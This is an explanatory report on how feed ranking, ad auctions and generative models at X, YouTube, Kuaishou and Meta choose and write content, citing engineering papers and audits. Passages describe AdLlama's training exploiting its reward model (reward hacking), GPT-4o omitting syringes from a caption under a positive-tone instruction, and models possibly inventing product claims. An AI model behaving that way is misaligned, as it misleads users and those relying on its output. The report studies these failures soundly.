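# Generative AI in social media feeds and advertising: effects on profit and harm

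## How feeds and advertisements are chosen and paid for

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a person scrolls through on a service such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X (Twitter until July 2023). Most people use these services for free, and the companies that run them earn their money mainly from advertisers, whose ads appear among the posts. A recommender system, a program that predicts what a given person will respond to, selects and orders the posts, while a separate system auctions the advertising slots. Since 2023 the companies have added generative models, which produce new text, images or video, to both systems. Some critics argue that this increases both profit and harm (the amplification argument). Others think the benefits are larger or the danger is overstated. Much of the disagreement is about what these systems reward, which depends on how they work.

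A chronological feed, the simplest kind, shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Twitter's feed was almost chronological until 2016, and Facebook still offers a chronological feed under a "Following" tab. Feed ranking instead chooses and orders posts automatically. The order matters a lot because few people reach the end of a feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. To measure how ranking affects a kind of content, such as political insults, researchers can compare how often it appears in a ranked feed and in a chronological one. The difference is called algorithmic amplification.

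Ranking systems mostly predict engagement, meaning measurable reactions to content such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Companies want revenue, or users who will still be there next year, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that there is no good way to connect a single choice of post with such distant goals, whereas every post brings immediate feedback on whether the person reacted. Companies therefore use engagement as a proxy, and they know it is imperfect. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of showings). Misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread across the site, and YouTube switched to ranking videos by how long it expected a person to watch.

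### A feed request, step by step

In 2023 Twitter published an unusually full account of what happened when someone opened its app. That system is no longer in use, but its basic design is still standard.

The software first gathered about 1,500 candidates from a pool of hundreds of millions of posts. On average, half came from accounts the person followed and half from strangers. To find suitable strangers, it looked at what the person's contacts had reacted to. It also sorted users and posts into some 145,000 communities and searched for posts that were popular in the person's own. On Facebook, a lightweight model cuts the posts from friends, Pages and groups down to about 500, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. A second system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, adds suggestions from Pages and groups the person may not follow.

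Next, a neural network with about 48 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training) took in thousands of facts about the person, the author and the post, and estimated the probability of each of ten reactions, such as a like, a reply or a retweet. Nobody had programmed it with a theory of what makes a post worth reading. Narayanan reduces the logic of such models to the question of how similar people reacted to similar posts, which they answer using records of past behaviour. He estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their behaviour on more than half a million videos.

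Even so, predictions of whether a given person will engage with a given post are weak. Narayanan notes that people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The method works in aggregate, over billions of small choices.

The software then combined the ten probabilities into one score per post, sorted the posts by score, and applied filters and rules of thumb to keep the feed varied. Facebook, for instance, tries not to show several videos in a row, and most platforms avoid runs of posts by the same author. Twitter's software added ads and suggestions of accounts to follow at the end. The whole process took under 1.5 seconds on average and ran about five billion times a day.

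### The value model

The formula that turns the predicted reactions into a single score is the value model. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw a useful distinction here. Estimating how likely a person is to reply to a post is a forecasting task, and a forecast can be right or wrong. Deciding how much a reply should count is a judgment that the company makes. In its usual form the value model is a weighted sum:

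score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), taken over all types of reaction

Facebook adopted a formula of this shape in 2018, with weights for likes, comments and reshares and an adjustment for how close the user was to the poster. Twitter went further and published its weights in 2023. As Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, no major platform had done so before. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1.0 and a reply 13.5, so that a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. (X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in August 2026.)

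Suppose that only likes and replies exist, and that the system has to order two posts for one reader. Post A, perhaps a holiday photograph, has a 10% chance of a like from this reader and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B, perhaps a complaint about parking, has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If both reactions carry a weight of 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, and the photograph goes first. With Twitter's weights the sums are:

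A: (0.5 × 0.10) + (13.5 × 0.01) = 0.185

B: (0.5 × 0.04) + (13.5 × 0.03) = 0.425

Now the complaint ranks first by a wide margin. (Counting a like as 1 and a reply as 27 doubles both scores, to 0.37 and 0.85, and keeps the order the same.) The posts, the reader and the forecasts are the same in both cases, so only the company's weights changed the order.

The weights multiply probabilities, not the number of likes or replies that a post has already collected. Replies are rarer than likes, so their smaller probability needs a larger weight to affect the total much. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's 2026 code, reports that this reason for unequal weights appears in the code itself. The same reasoning probably applied in 2023. If so, the ratio of 27 does not mean that Twitter thought a reply 27 times as valuable as a like.

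Li and Gao also point out that because the formula adds up predicted reactions, enough of one can make up for the absence of another. At the 2023 weights, a post that nobody is likely to reply to can match a post with a 1% chance of a reply if its chance of a like is 27 percentage points higher. Changing the weights changes this rate of exchange, but some rate will exist as long as the formula is a sum.

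Outsiders also cannot reconstruct a feed from published weights. Twitter did not release its trained models or the data behind them, because that would have exposed users' private behaviour, and nobody outside the company can calculate the engagement probabilities without the models. A higher score also does not necessarily increase a post's audience in proportion. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, but Narayanan warned against concluding that those posts reached two to four times as many people. Only the company can measure the actual gain, by running experiments, because it depends on how users react to the posts and how the system responds to those reactions.

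### The ad auction

Platforms select advertisements separately from other posts, although the arithmetic is similar. An advertiser specifies an audience, for example by age, location and interests, and the action it wants people to take. The action it pays for, such as a purchase or an app installation, is called a conversion. Whenever a slot opens in someone's feed, the system collects the ads whose audience includes that person and holds an instant auction among them.

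The highest bid does not necessarily win. Instagram tells its users that the winner is the ad with the highest total value, which depends on the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that this person will take the action the advertiser wants, and the quality of the ad. Power Digital, a marketing agency, writes the relationship out:

total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + quality

Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists a similar mix of bids, campaign goals and quality scores for ads that Google places on other websites.

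Suppose one advertiser offers $20 for each purchase, and a person who sees its ad has a 0.5% chance of buying. A second advertiser offers $8, with a 1.5% chance. If the two ads are of equal quality, the lower bid wins, because the first ad is worth $20 × 0.005 = $0.10 per showing and the second is worth $8 × 0.015 = $0.12. Over a thousand showings, the first ad would bring five purchases and at most $100, while the second would bring fifteen purchases and at most $120.

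The first advertiser could respond by raising its bid or improving its ad. If better text lifts the response rate from 0.5% to 0.625%, the ad is worth $0.125 per showing and wins the slot at the old bid, even though the change adds only one purchase for every 800 showings. An advertiser that can write slightly more effective ads at almost no cost has an obvious reason to do so, as does a platform that can write them for it.

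The quality term can reverse the result again. A difference in quality worth one cent would return the slot to the second ad, at $0.13 against $0.125. Instagram says that its quality score considers how many people hide an ad and whether it uses sensationalised language or "engagement bait", but it does not say how many cents a poor score takes off an ad's total. The size of that penalty matters because the response rate alone is a crude guide to what people want to see. Narayanan gives the example of online ads with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus. Click-through rates for ads are so low that the system counts an ad as a success if one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity. It takes the disgust of the other 999 into account only if the company has built in a way to measure it.

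Advertisers pay in different ways, and the differences affect the posts as well as the ads. Another group writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates brand advertising, which is meant to make people remember a product, from performance advertising, which is meant to make them act now. YouTube and TikTok typically charge by the view, so they have reason to keep people watching. Facebook and X more often charge for actions, so they have more reason to keep people clicking and responding. The group concludes from this that feeds are "optimized to be good for advertisers first and users second". This fairly describes which outcomes bring in money directly, but it may be too strong as a general statement, since a platform whose feed people dislike will eventually have no audience to sell to advertisers. When an advertiser pays only for conversions, an option that Google offers,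 the platform earns nothing from showing an ad that doesn't produce one, so it bears the cost of its own bad predictions.

### What the auctions earn

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.60 billion for the three months to the end of September 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of this, or nearly 98%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). An average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of the company's apps each day in September, so advertising revenue was roughly $17 per daily user over the quarter, or about 19 cents a day. Operating income was $13 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, calculates that it would have been $22.9 billion without a charge for a legal settlement over the safety of young users.

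Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price per ad. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that the number rose 10% and the price 14%, which together account for almost all of the growth in revenue. Better feed ranking can contribute to the rise in number, because people who scroll for longer see more ads. Better prediction and better ads can contribute to the rise in price, because advertisers will pay more to show an ad that is more likely to produce a sale. But a growing number of users and a strong economy would also raise these figures, so nobody can tell from the totals how much of the increase is due to AI of any kind.

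### Generative models, and the two places where they enter

The models described so far are predictive. They take in a person and a post or ad, and output a number. A generative model outputs content instead. One that produces text is called a large language model (LLM). Engineers build it by training a neural network on a vast quantity of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. The trained model can write fluently on most subjects, but what it writes isn't necessarily useful to the company that deploys it.

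Engineers commonly steer an LLM towards a particular kind of output by training a second model, called a reward model, to score what the LLM writes. The reward model might learn from people who pick the better of two answers, until it can predict their choices for new pairs. During reinforcement learning, the LLM writes several versions of, say, an advertisement, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the LLM to make versions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many thousands of rounds, the LLM's writing shifts towards whatever scores highly, which could equally be accurate text, polite text or ads that get clicks.

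Platforms can use generative models in two distinct ways. The first is to choose content. The model, or the technology behind it, helps work out what a post is about, which candidates to gather, or how a person will react to them. The value model and the auction can stay the same but use better estimates. In the auction above, a better chooser would find the people who have a 1% chance of buying the $20 product and show them the ad, unchanged.

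The second place is in making content. Here the model writes the ad, post or reply, which changes the response rate, as when the better text raised it from 0.5% to 0.625%. The model adds to the supply of content instead of only selecting from what people and companies have already produced, and reinforcement learning can fit what it adds to the reactions that the ranking system or auction rewards. An advertiser can raise the response rate by describing a product more clearly or by describing it falsely. If both versions persuade the same number of people to buy, the term for bid and response rate is the same for each. Only the quality term, or a rule from outside the auction, could then separate the honest ad from the dishonest one.

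## Generative models in feed ranking and ad selection

The process of gathering candidates, predicting reactions, weighting them and sorting predates large language models (LLMs), and most of it survives. Since 2023, engineers have changed how the steps are carried out. Some platforms use an LLM to label posts and pass the labels to the ranker. Some have rebuilt the ranker as a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, which takes in a person's history as a sequence and predicts the next reactions. A few have trained models that output the identifier of the next video, much as a chatbot outputs the next word. In all these cases, the model helps select content but doesn't write anything for users to read.

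Using an LLM to label posts is the smallest change. A conventional ranker learns about a post mainly from people's reactions, and there are few of those in the first minutes after it is published. An LLM can process the text immediately. In code that X published in 2025, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, found 13 labels and other annotations that X's LLM, Grok, can supply for each post. They cover spam, gore, topic, political inclination and "slop", a common name for low-grade AI content. Filters can use the labels to remove posts, and the ranking model can use some of them as extra inputs for its predictions.

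A transformer can make forecasts from an ordered record of what a person did, whereas Twitter's 2023 network needed thousands of separate facts. A transformer's central operation, called attention, calculates how much each item in a sequence should affect how the model processes the others. For example, the model can use the word "river" to interpret "bank" in the same sentence. Similarly, three recent videos about marathon training in a person's viewing history can change what a click on a shoe advertisement predicts.

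### Recommenders that generate the next item

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which YouTube built from a version of Gemini, Google's LLM. Gemini's vocabulary consists of words and pieces of words, so it cannot identify one video among billions. The engineers therefore give every video a "Semantic ID", a short string of codes computed from features such as its text, pictures and sound. The first code has 2,048 possible values, the second has 1,024, and each further code makes a finer distinction. Training gives videos that people often watch together more similar codes, so the ID reflects audiences as well as content.

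The engineers then train Gemini on about 260 billion more tokens (words, pieces of words and video codes). Half of the examples come from watch histories and half from descriptions of videos. In the last stage, the model receives a person's recent history of roughly 100 videos and learns to output the ID of the next video the person clicked. The engineers score each click with a handcrafted reward and sample the training examples according to those scores. In use, the model outputs several likely IDs, and ordinary software looks up the videos. Fewer than 5% of the IDs don't match any video.

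YouTube uses PLUM in production to gather candidate videos, which later stages then rank. In live tests, engineers compared adding PLUM's suggestions to the candidate pool with adding the same number from their best existing system. With PLUM, click-through rate on the panel of suggestions was 0.76% higher for long videos and 4.96% higher for Shorts, YouTube's short format. These increases are relative, so a click-through rate of 5% would rise to about 5.04% and 5.25%. The number of engaged users rose by 0.07% and 0.28%, and a measure of satisfaction by 0.06% and 0.39%. PLUM also drew on a much wider range of videos, which is evidence against the view that generative recommenders narrow what people see. It spread 95% of its showings over 2.6 times as many different long videos, and 13 times as many Shorts, as the older system did.

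Most of this benefit seems to come from the records of viewers' behaviour and the new design, and rather little from what Gemini had learned from general text. He and colleagues also trained a copy that started from random numbers instead of from Gemini. After the same training on YouTube's data, the Gemini version placed the video that a person watched next among its first ten suggestions 28% of the time, and the copy did so 27% of the time. Without the long middle stage of training on YouTube's data, the figures were 23% and 19%.

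At the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, Deng, Wang and colleagues replaced the whole sequence of gathering and ranking videos with one generative model and reported a 1.6% increase in watch time (*OneRec*, 2025). The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a later one-week test on 5% of traffic in two feeds with 400 million daily users. On its own, the generative model roughly matched the old system, with time in the app up by 0.01% and 0.06% in the two feeds. When the engineers added a reward model to pick among its outputs, time in the app rose by 0.54% and 1.24%. For someone who spends an hour a day there, that would be about 19 and 45 more seconds a day. Kuaishou then extended the system to about a quarter of all requests.

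A platform that ranks this way no longer needs a separate value model, but it still has to decide which reactions count, and it does so when it defines the reward. In the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou compares two kinds of reward, one from a model that blends several goals and one computed mainly from playing time. Interactions such as likes were higher with the blended reward, while time in the app, which Kuaishou treats as its most important metric, was higher with the playing-time reward. Twitter once expressed this judgment about which reactions count as a short list of weights. Now it shapes the model during training, and someone examining the finished model could not recover it.

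### X's published ranker

X has kept the weights separate. It rebuilt its ranker as a transformer and released the code in a new repository on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish all the code that selects posts and advertisements. X substantially updated the repository on 15 May, and its documentation describes what happens when someone opens the "For You" feed (X, 2026).

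The system first retrieves posts it might show a person. A component called Thunder holds recent posts from all users in memory and supplies those from accounts the person follows. For posts by strangers, one neural network turns the person's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into another list. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Posts with the highest totals become candidates. This cuts millions of posts to hundreds or thousands. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

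The ranker, Phoenix, then ranks the posts. X adapted its transformer code from Grok-1, an LLM that xAI had released openly. X trained this architecture on records of engagement, and does not have Grok read and judge each post. According to the ranker's documentation, *Phoenix*, the inputs to the published version are numerical codes for the person, for posts and their authors, and for what the person did with earlier posts. Like its predecessors, Phoenix therefore infers a person's tastes from past behaviour. A separate service, Grox, processes the content of posts, for example to detect spam, sort posts into categories and enforce X's policies.

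Phoenix processes many candidate posts together, but X blocks attention between them. A post's score can therefore depend on the person's history but not on the other posts in the batch.

For each candidate, the model estimates the probability of 15 actions. Eleven are signs of interest, such as a like, a reply, a click, a share or lingering over the post. The other four are "not interested", a mute, a block and a report. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for those four, and adds up the results, as Twitter's did in 2023. In the earlier example, a complaint about parking scored 0.425 and beat a holiday photograph, which scored 0.185. If the complaint also had a 0.5% chance of getting its author blocked, and a block had a weight of −60 (an invented figure), its score would drop by 0.30 to 0.125, below the photograph's. Further steps lower the scores of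 posts by an author who has already appeared, adjust the scores of strangers' posts, and remove spam and violent material from the final selection. A module that X added in May inserts the ads and tracks sensitive content around them.

X writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That claim describes the forecasts. The company still chooses the weights, and Li and Gao note that the 2026 system kept the additive formula. If the weights stay the same, a better forecasting model will find more of whatever they reward, including angry replies if replies are weighted heavily.

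Outsiders could not see the weights for most of 2026. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, examined the January release and found no weights, trained model, training data or advertising code. The May update added the ads module and a small trained model, with a demonstration set of 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour window. X's two documents disagree about the small model's dimensions. The published model is a smaller snapshot of the one that serves real users, which learns continuously from new data. The working weights came out on 13 August. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it.

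Even a complete set of weights would not explain the forecasts. The computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argued in January, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, that the new code is less transparent than it looks. He says readers of earlier versions could find signs in the code of special treatment for particular accounts and parties. Now a trained model makes the selection, and any similar preference could be in its parameters.

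### What an auditor can and cannot see

Bekavac and Mayer tested how far published code allows an outside audit. They worked on X's older repository, which Twitter opened in 2023 and X last updated in September 2025, and not on the one that contains Phoenix's 2026 code. It holds about 615,000 lines. The two researchers started from the finished feed and traced each decision backwards to whatever produced it, leaving out code that the running product never calls. They sorted what they found into four tiers:

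| Tier | What the repository contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| Class II, parameter-dependent | The logic, while X sets the numbers elsewhere | The factor that lowers the scores of strangers' posts |
| Class III, interface only | A call to an outside service or model, and the form of its answer | Grok's labels |
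| Class IV, opaque | A name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

Three of these tiers apply when X scores a reply for a user who does not follow its author. The software checks the reply's age (Class I), and an outside model predicts 15 reactions to it (Class III). The software then weights those predictions using values that X supplies at run time (Class II); in the published code, all 30 possible weights are set to zero. Finally, the software multiplies the score by 0.75 because the post is a reply, and by 0.75 again because the user does not follow its author. This reduces the score to 0.5625 of its value, unless X has changed those factors too.

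The researchers found 13 points where running code depends on something that X has not published. The missing pieces include the ranking models, the production weights, the definitions of Grok's labels, the criteria for "evergreen" posts and the entire product behind a row of videos in the feed. Another 36 references looked like similar gaps but belonged to leftover 2023 code that the feed no longer uses, so an auditor who didn't check whether the code was still in use would have reported on mechanisms that X had abandoned.

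Paid verification is an example of how influence on ranking can become hidden. In the 2023 code, anyone could read the multipliers for paying subscribers' posts. In the 2025 code, those multipliers are gone or no longer run, and the ranking model receives the author's subscription status as one of its inputs. That status may raise a post's score, lower it or have no effect, and only someone with access to the model could find out which.

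LLM labels make matters worse, partly because nobody outside X knows what they mean. The code contains a label for "low quality", but the standard that a post must meet is in Grok's instructions and parameters. If Grok misjudged a dialect or a political view, the filters would apply the error. Another label sorts posts by political leaning, with categories including left, right and neutral. A comment in the code describes this label as a statistic with no effect on recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. They also found code that can log how many posts of each leaning a given user receives, although it is turned off in the published settings.

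Grok may also give the same post a different label on a second run. X generates each label once and stores it, so an auditor would need the stored labels to reconstruct a past decision. Publishing Grok's instructions and parameters would move the labels from Class III to Class II but would not remove that need.

Bekavac and Mayer also put part of the older software, Twitter's 2023 abuse classifier, in Class III, because its parameters and training data were missing. They accept that some secrecy is reasonable, since spammers would exploit a full account of the filters. Their findings cover only the released code, so they don't show which settings X uses, how often a mechanism acts or what it does to people's feeds. Under their scheme, the August 2026 weights would move an important component of the newer system from Class II to Class I, provided that X uses the published numbers. Musk promised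 in July to let third parties check that X's public code matches its live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Meta's ad model

Meta has not published a comparable repository for its ads, so outsiders depend on what its engineers write. The most recent account is *Meta’s Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). GEM predicts clicks and conversions, so it contributes to the estimated action rate in the ad auction. Despite its name, it does not generate ads.

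Meta used to build separate prediction systems for different places and purposes, such as clicks on Facebook or purchases after an ad on Instagram. The 2026 version of GEM is one large model that learns from all of them. A pattern in people's behaviour on one app can therefore improve predictions on another, and an engineering improvement applies everywhere at once.

Behind this lies a hope that ad prediction will improve with size as predictably as language models have. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Kunlun*, describe the architecture. It combines long sequences of a person's clicks, purchases and ad views with hundreds or thousands of other facts, such as demographics and details of the ad. It also encodes the time between events, since a click from yesterday predicts more than one from last month. The engineers measure error relative to a forecaster that knows only the average click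 rate, and they describe its decline with a simple law:

error = starting error − η × log(compute ÷ starting compute)

Here η is a constant that reflects how efficiently the design turns computation into accuracy. Under this law, every doubling of compute reduces the error by the same amount, but the tenth doubling needs 512 times as much additional computation as the first. A company would keep paying for more compute only if very small improvements were worth a great deal, as they are at Meta's scale. Kunlun's advantage over an older Meta design grew from 0.31% to 0.79% as the computation per prediction rose thirtyfold. Hou and colleagues report that Kunlun's η is about twice that of Meta's previous best design, partly because Kunlun keeps the chips busier. Deploying it in major ad models improved "topline metrics", which they do not name, by 1.2%.

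GEM is too slow and needs too much computing power to evaluate every ad while a page loads, so smaller models do that work, and Meta transfers to them some of what GEM has learned. The established method, knowledge distillation, trains a small model to imitate the large one's prediction, a single number that carries little of the information used to produce it. *LoopFM* (2026), by engineers at Meta, also gives the small models GEM's internal representations, which are long lists of numbers that summarise a person's history. GEM does not have to run during the auction. Li and colleagues write that this doubles the amount of transferred learning without adding computation or delay.

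Meta reports that GEM has delivered 18.9% more conversions and a 12% higher click-through rate across its ad surfaces. It also reports that conversions for "targeted users" rose over the past year by 5.8% on Facebook, 4.1% on Instagram and 1.6% off Meta's sites. These increases are relative. If 5 in every 1,000 ad showings had led to a purchase, an 18.9% increase would bring that to just under 6.

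Nobody outside Meta can rerun the comparison, because only the company has the models, the advertising records and the groups of users on whom it tested the models. Outsiders also can't trace the 18.9% back to Kunlun's much smaller numbers, which measure different things. A better forecasting model can increase conversions by finding people whom the ad persuades or people who were about to buy the product anyway. Both kinds of purchase are recorded as conversions, but only the first brings the advertiser new business. Separating them requires an experiment that withholds the ad from a random group. Showing whether the buyers were glad of their purchases would require further evidence.

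### Harms that need no engagement motive

The models discussed so far do what the company wants, and critics worry that they do it too well. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025), researchers at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, instead list harms that arise from errors and well-meant instructions. These harms could occur even on a platform that carried no advertising and ignored engagement.

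They call one of these "sanitization". A company might ask a model to caption images in a positive tone where possible, to keep the service pleasant. The researchers gave that instruction to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, along with a photograph of litter that included used syringes. The model wrote a caption inviting people to join a movement for a cleaner planet and left out the syringes. Without the instruction, it described them accurately. If a later safety check covers only the caption, the image will pass and may reach people the check was supposed to protect. The same could happen with posts that promote self-harm or disordered eating.

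Models also infer personal traits that nobody has given them. When asked to recommend fashion for a 25-year-old stock trader, GPT-4o suggested men's clothing. It also wrote travel checklists for two people, Michael and Ali, based on little more than their names. Michael's list included organising his documents, while Ali's included making sure that his passport was valid for six months. Both lists included telling the bank about the trip, in Michael's case to avoid problems with access and in Ali's to prevent the bank from freezing his accounts. In a feed, such a guess could determine what a person sees without appearing on the screen, so nothing would prompt the person to correct it.

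The opposite mistake is to ignore a trait that someone has mentioned on purpose. When Herlihy and colleagues told GPT-4o not to refer to sensitive characteristics and asked it to expand a search for outfits for women over 50, it suggested phrases such as "classic wardrobe staples for timeless style". Searching for those phrases would probably return results that suit the default customer better than the person searching. They also warn that a model may invent claims, such as that a product is safe for a vulnerable group when nothing in its description supports this.

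The researchers produced these examples by prompting one model, which newer ones have since overtaken. The examples show that the failures are possible, but not how often they occur on Pinterest or anywhere else. The researchers propose practical remedies. A platform can pass along the traits that users deliberately include in a search and filter out those the model added. Because sanitization leaves a harmless-looking caption, safety checks also have to compare the caption with the original image.

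## Generating ads and posts and training on clicks

In November 2023, Meta began offering advertisers text written by an LLM. The feature, Text Generation, is part of Ads Manager, the software businesses use to set up campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. An advertiser enters a line of ad text, and the model generates alternative wordings. The advertiser can accept, edit or ignore these, or request more, and can run up to five versions of one ad. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

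Meta's engineers trained the first models behind this feature to imitate good rewrites of existing ads. They started with a small version of Llama 2 Chat, an LLM that Meta had released openly. A larger LLM wrote the first set of rewrites, following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question", and contractors later added their own. A model trained this way learns to write ads like those examples. The training uses no data on how people on Facebook react to ads, although Meta has an enormous amount of it.

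*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used those records to build AdLlama, the first LLM trained by reinforcement learning to write ads on Facebook. The paper gives an unusually full account of how a platform trained a generative model on its users' clicks. All the researchers were current or former Meta employees.

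### From clicks to a reward

Advertisers had long used a Meta tool to test several human-written texts for the same ad. The engineers used these tests to collect pairs of ads that were identical except for the body text. Unrelated ads also differ in picture, product and audience, so comparing their click-through rates (CTRs) reveals little about their wording. The engineers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, and marked the text with the higher CTR in each pair as preferred. This gave them about 7 million pairs.

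They used the pairs to train a reward model. The training relied on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning the results of paired contests into ratings. The difference between two texts' scores, r(A) and r(B), sets the probability that A gets the higher CTR:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two texts have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises A's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. During training, the engineers adjust the reward model so that the formula gives high probabilities to the actual results. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual winner. If a text with a lead of 1 wins, the penalty is 0.31, and if it loses, the penalty is 1.31. The penalty for a wrong prediction grows with the model's confidence in it.

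The engineers also tried training a reward model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, which was what they needed it to do.

The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Noise in the data probably explains part of this weak result. A text with a CTR of 3% and 2,000 showings gets about 60 clicks, and chance commonly moves that number up or down by seven or eight. A text that is 7% better would lead by only four clicks, so the worse text must often have won. A small advantage can still be useful if it reflects patterns of wording that work across millions of ads.

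### The training objective

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted AdLlama in small steps to make the average value of this expression as large as possible:

r(x, y) − β × KL(new model, reference model) − α × length(y)

Here x is the text the model starts from and y is the version it writes. The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score, which stands in for clicks.

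The second term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the version that training starts from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each text the new model writes, the text's probability under the new model is divided by its probability under the reference model, and the divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios. It is zero if both models give every text the same probability, and it grows as the new model concentrates on wordings that the reference model would rarely produce.

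The third term subtracts an amount for every token in the ad. The engineers added it because the model otherwise tended to write overly long texts. The constants β and α set the size of the two penalties.

Suppose the model writes two versions of the bookshop's ad. In this invented example, the first has 50 tokens and a score of 2.0, and the second has 90 tokens and a score of 2.2. If α is 0.01, the length penalties are 0.5 and 0.9. The drift penalty depends on the model and the starting text, so it is the same for both, say 0.3. The totals are 1.2 and 1.0, so training pushes the model towards the shorter version even though the reward model predicts more clicks for the longer one.

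The penalties did not fully solve the problem of an imperfect reward model. Jiang and colleagues could reliably keep raising the reward model's scores, but after a certain number of training steps the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The likely cause is overoptimisation, also known as reward hacking, in which training exploits the reward model's errors. The engineers saved copies of AdLlama during training and chose one from before the decline, using a small number of human judgments and a second reward model trained on different data.

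### What happened when advertisers used it

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly assigned about half of them to AdLlama and the rest to an improved imitation model. During the test, the advertisers created about 640,000 variations of direct-response ads, which ask for an immediate action. The researchers counted the views and clicks that all these ads received in Facebook's mobile feed.

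Advertisers with AdLlama had a CTR 6.7% higher than the others. The rate rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks for every thousand showings. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about three times in a hundred (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the test is good evidence that AdLlama raised CTR but doesn't establish precisely by how much. A simpler calculation that pools all the clicks and showings in each group gives 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative gain of 13%.

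AdLlama's users also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 per user compared with 16.8, though the number of ads did not change. Jiang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions better. The extra variations may also explain part of the gain in clicks, because a delivery system with more versions to choose from is more likely to find one that works.

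The test compared two AI models, so it does not show how either compares with human copywriters. Jiang and colleagues describe the gain as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but the test measured clicks, not purchases. They acknowledge that click-through rate is a proxy for conversion rate, which they avoided because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. If the extra clicks came from people who were only curious, an advertiser who pays per click would have paid more and sold nothing extra.

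### What the reward leaves out

Neither the score nor the penalties measure whether an ad is true or whether the buyer was later satisfied. Suppose one version of the bookshop's ad promises half-price novels when the shop has no such sale. The reward model has no list of the shop's prices, so it can score the promise only by its likely effect on clicks.

Some features of the training make such inventions less likely. The training texts came from ads that had already run on Facebook, so they had passed whatever review Meta applied at the time. The drift penalty also keeps AdLlama close to a model that learned to rewrite ads without changing the offer. That protection is imperfect because the imitation models learned partly from examples written by another LLM, and the researchers say those examples contained more hallucinations (invented statements) than the human-written ones.

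The paper describes two checks on the output. The first is using a saved copy of the model from before its text deteriorated, which guards against nonsense more than falsehood. The second is requiring advertisers to select each text before Facebook would show it. An honest advertiser who reads the suggestions would remove an invented sale, but a busy one might not notice it and a dishonest one has no reason to remove it. Meta's ad review and the quality term in the auction can still stop or demote a finished ad, but neither is part of the training reward.

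Jiang and colleagues list several things that future versions might balance against clicks, including creativity, the advertiser's preferred tone and the variety of ads that users see, but they do not list accuracy. The study did not measure accuracy either, so it provides no evidence that AdLlama made ads less truthful. Other researchers have tested separately whether training on an audience's approval makes models deceive.

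### Automating the rest of the campaign

AdLlama learned from a fixed set of past results. Jiang and colleagues suggested that a later model could learn repeatedly from the performance of its own ads and so discover styles that no advertiser had tried. By June 2026, Meta was selling something similar. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* that a new tool in Ads Manager identifies which of a company's ads are doing well, uses them to generate more ads and tests the new ones. Meta described this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next", and initially offered the tool only to selected advertisers. According to PPC Land, Meta's text suggestions also draw on past ad performance and now extend to words inside the picture. Meta could use results to guide new ads without retraining the model on them, and it is unclear from the announcement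 which it does.

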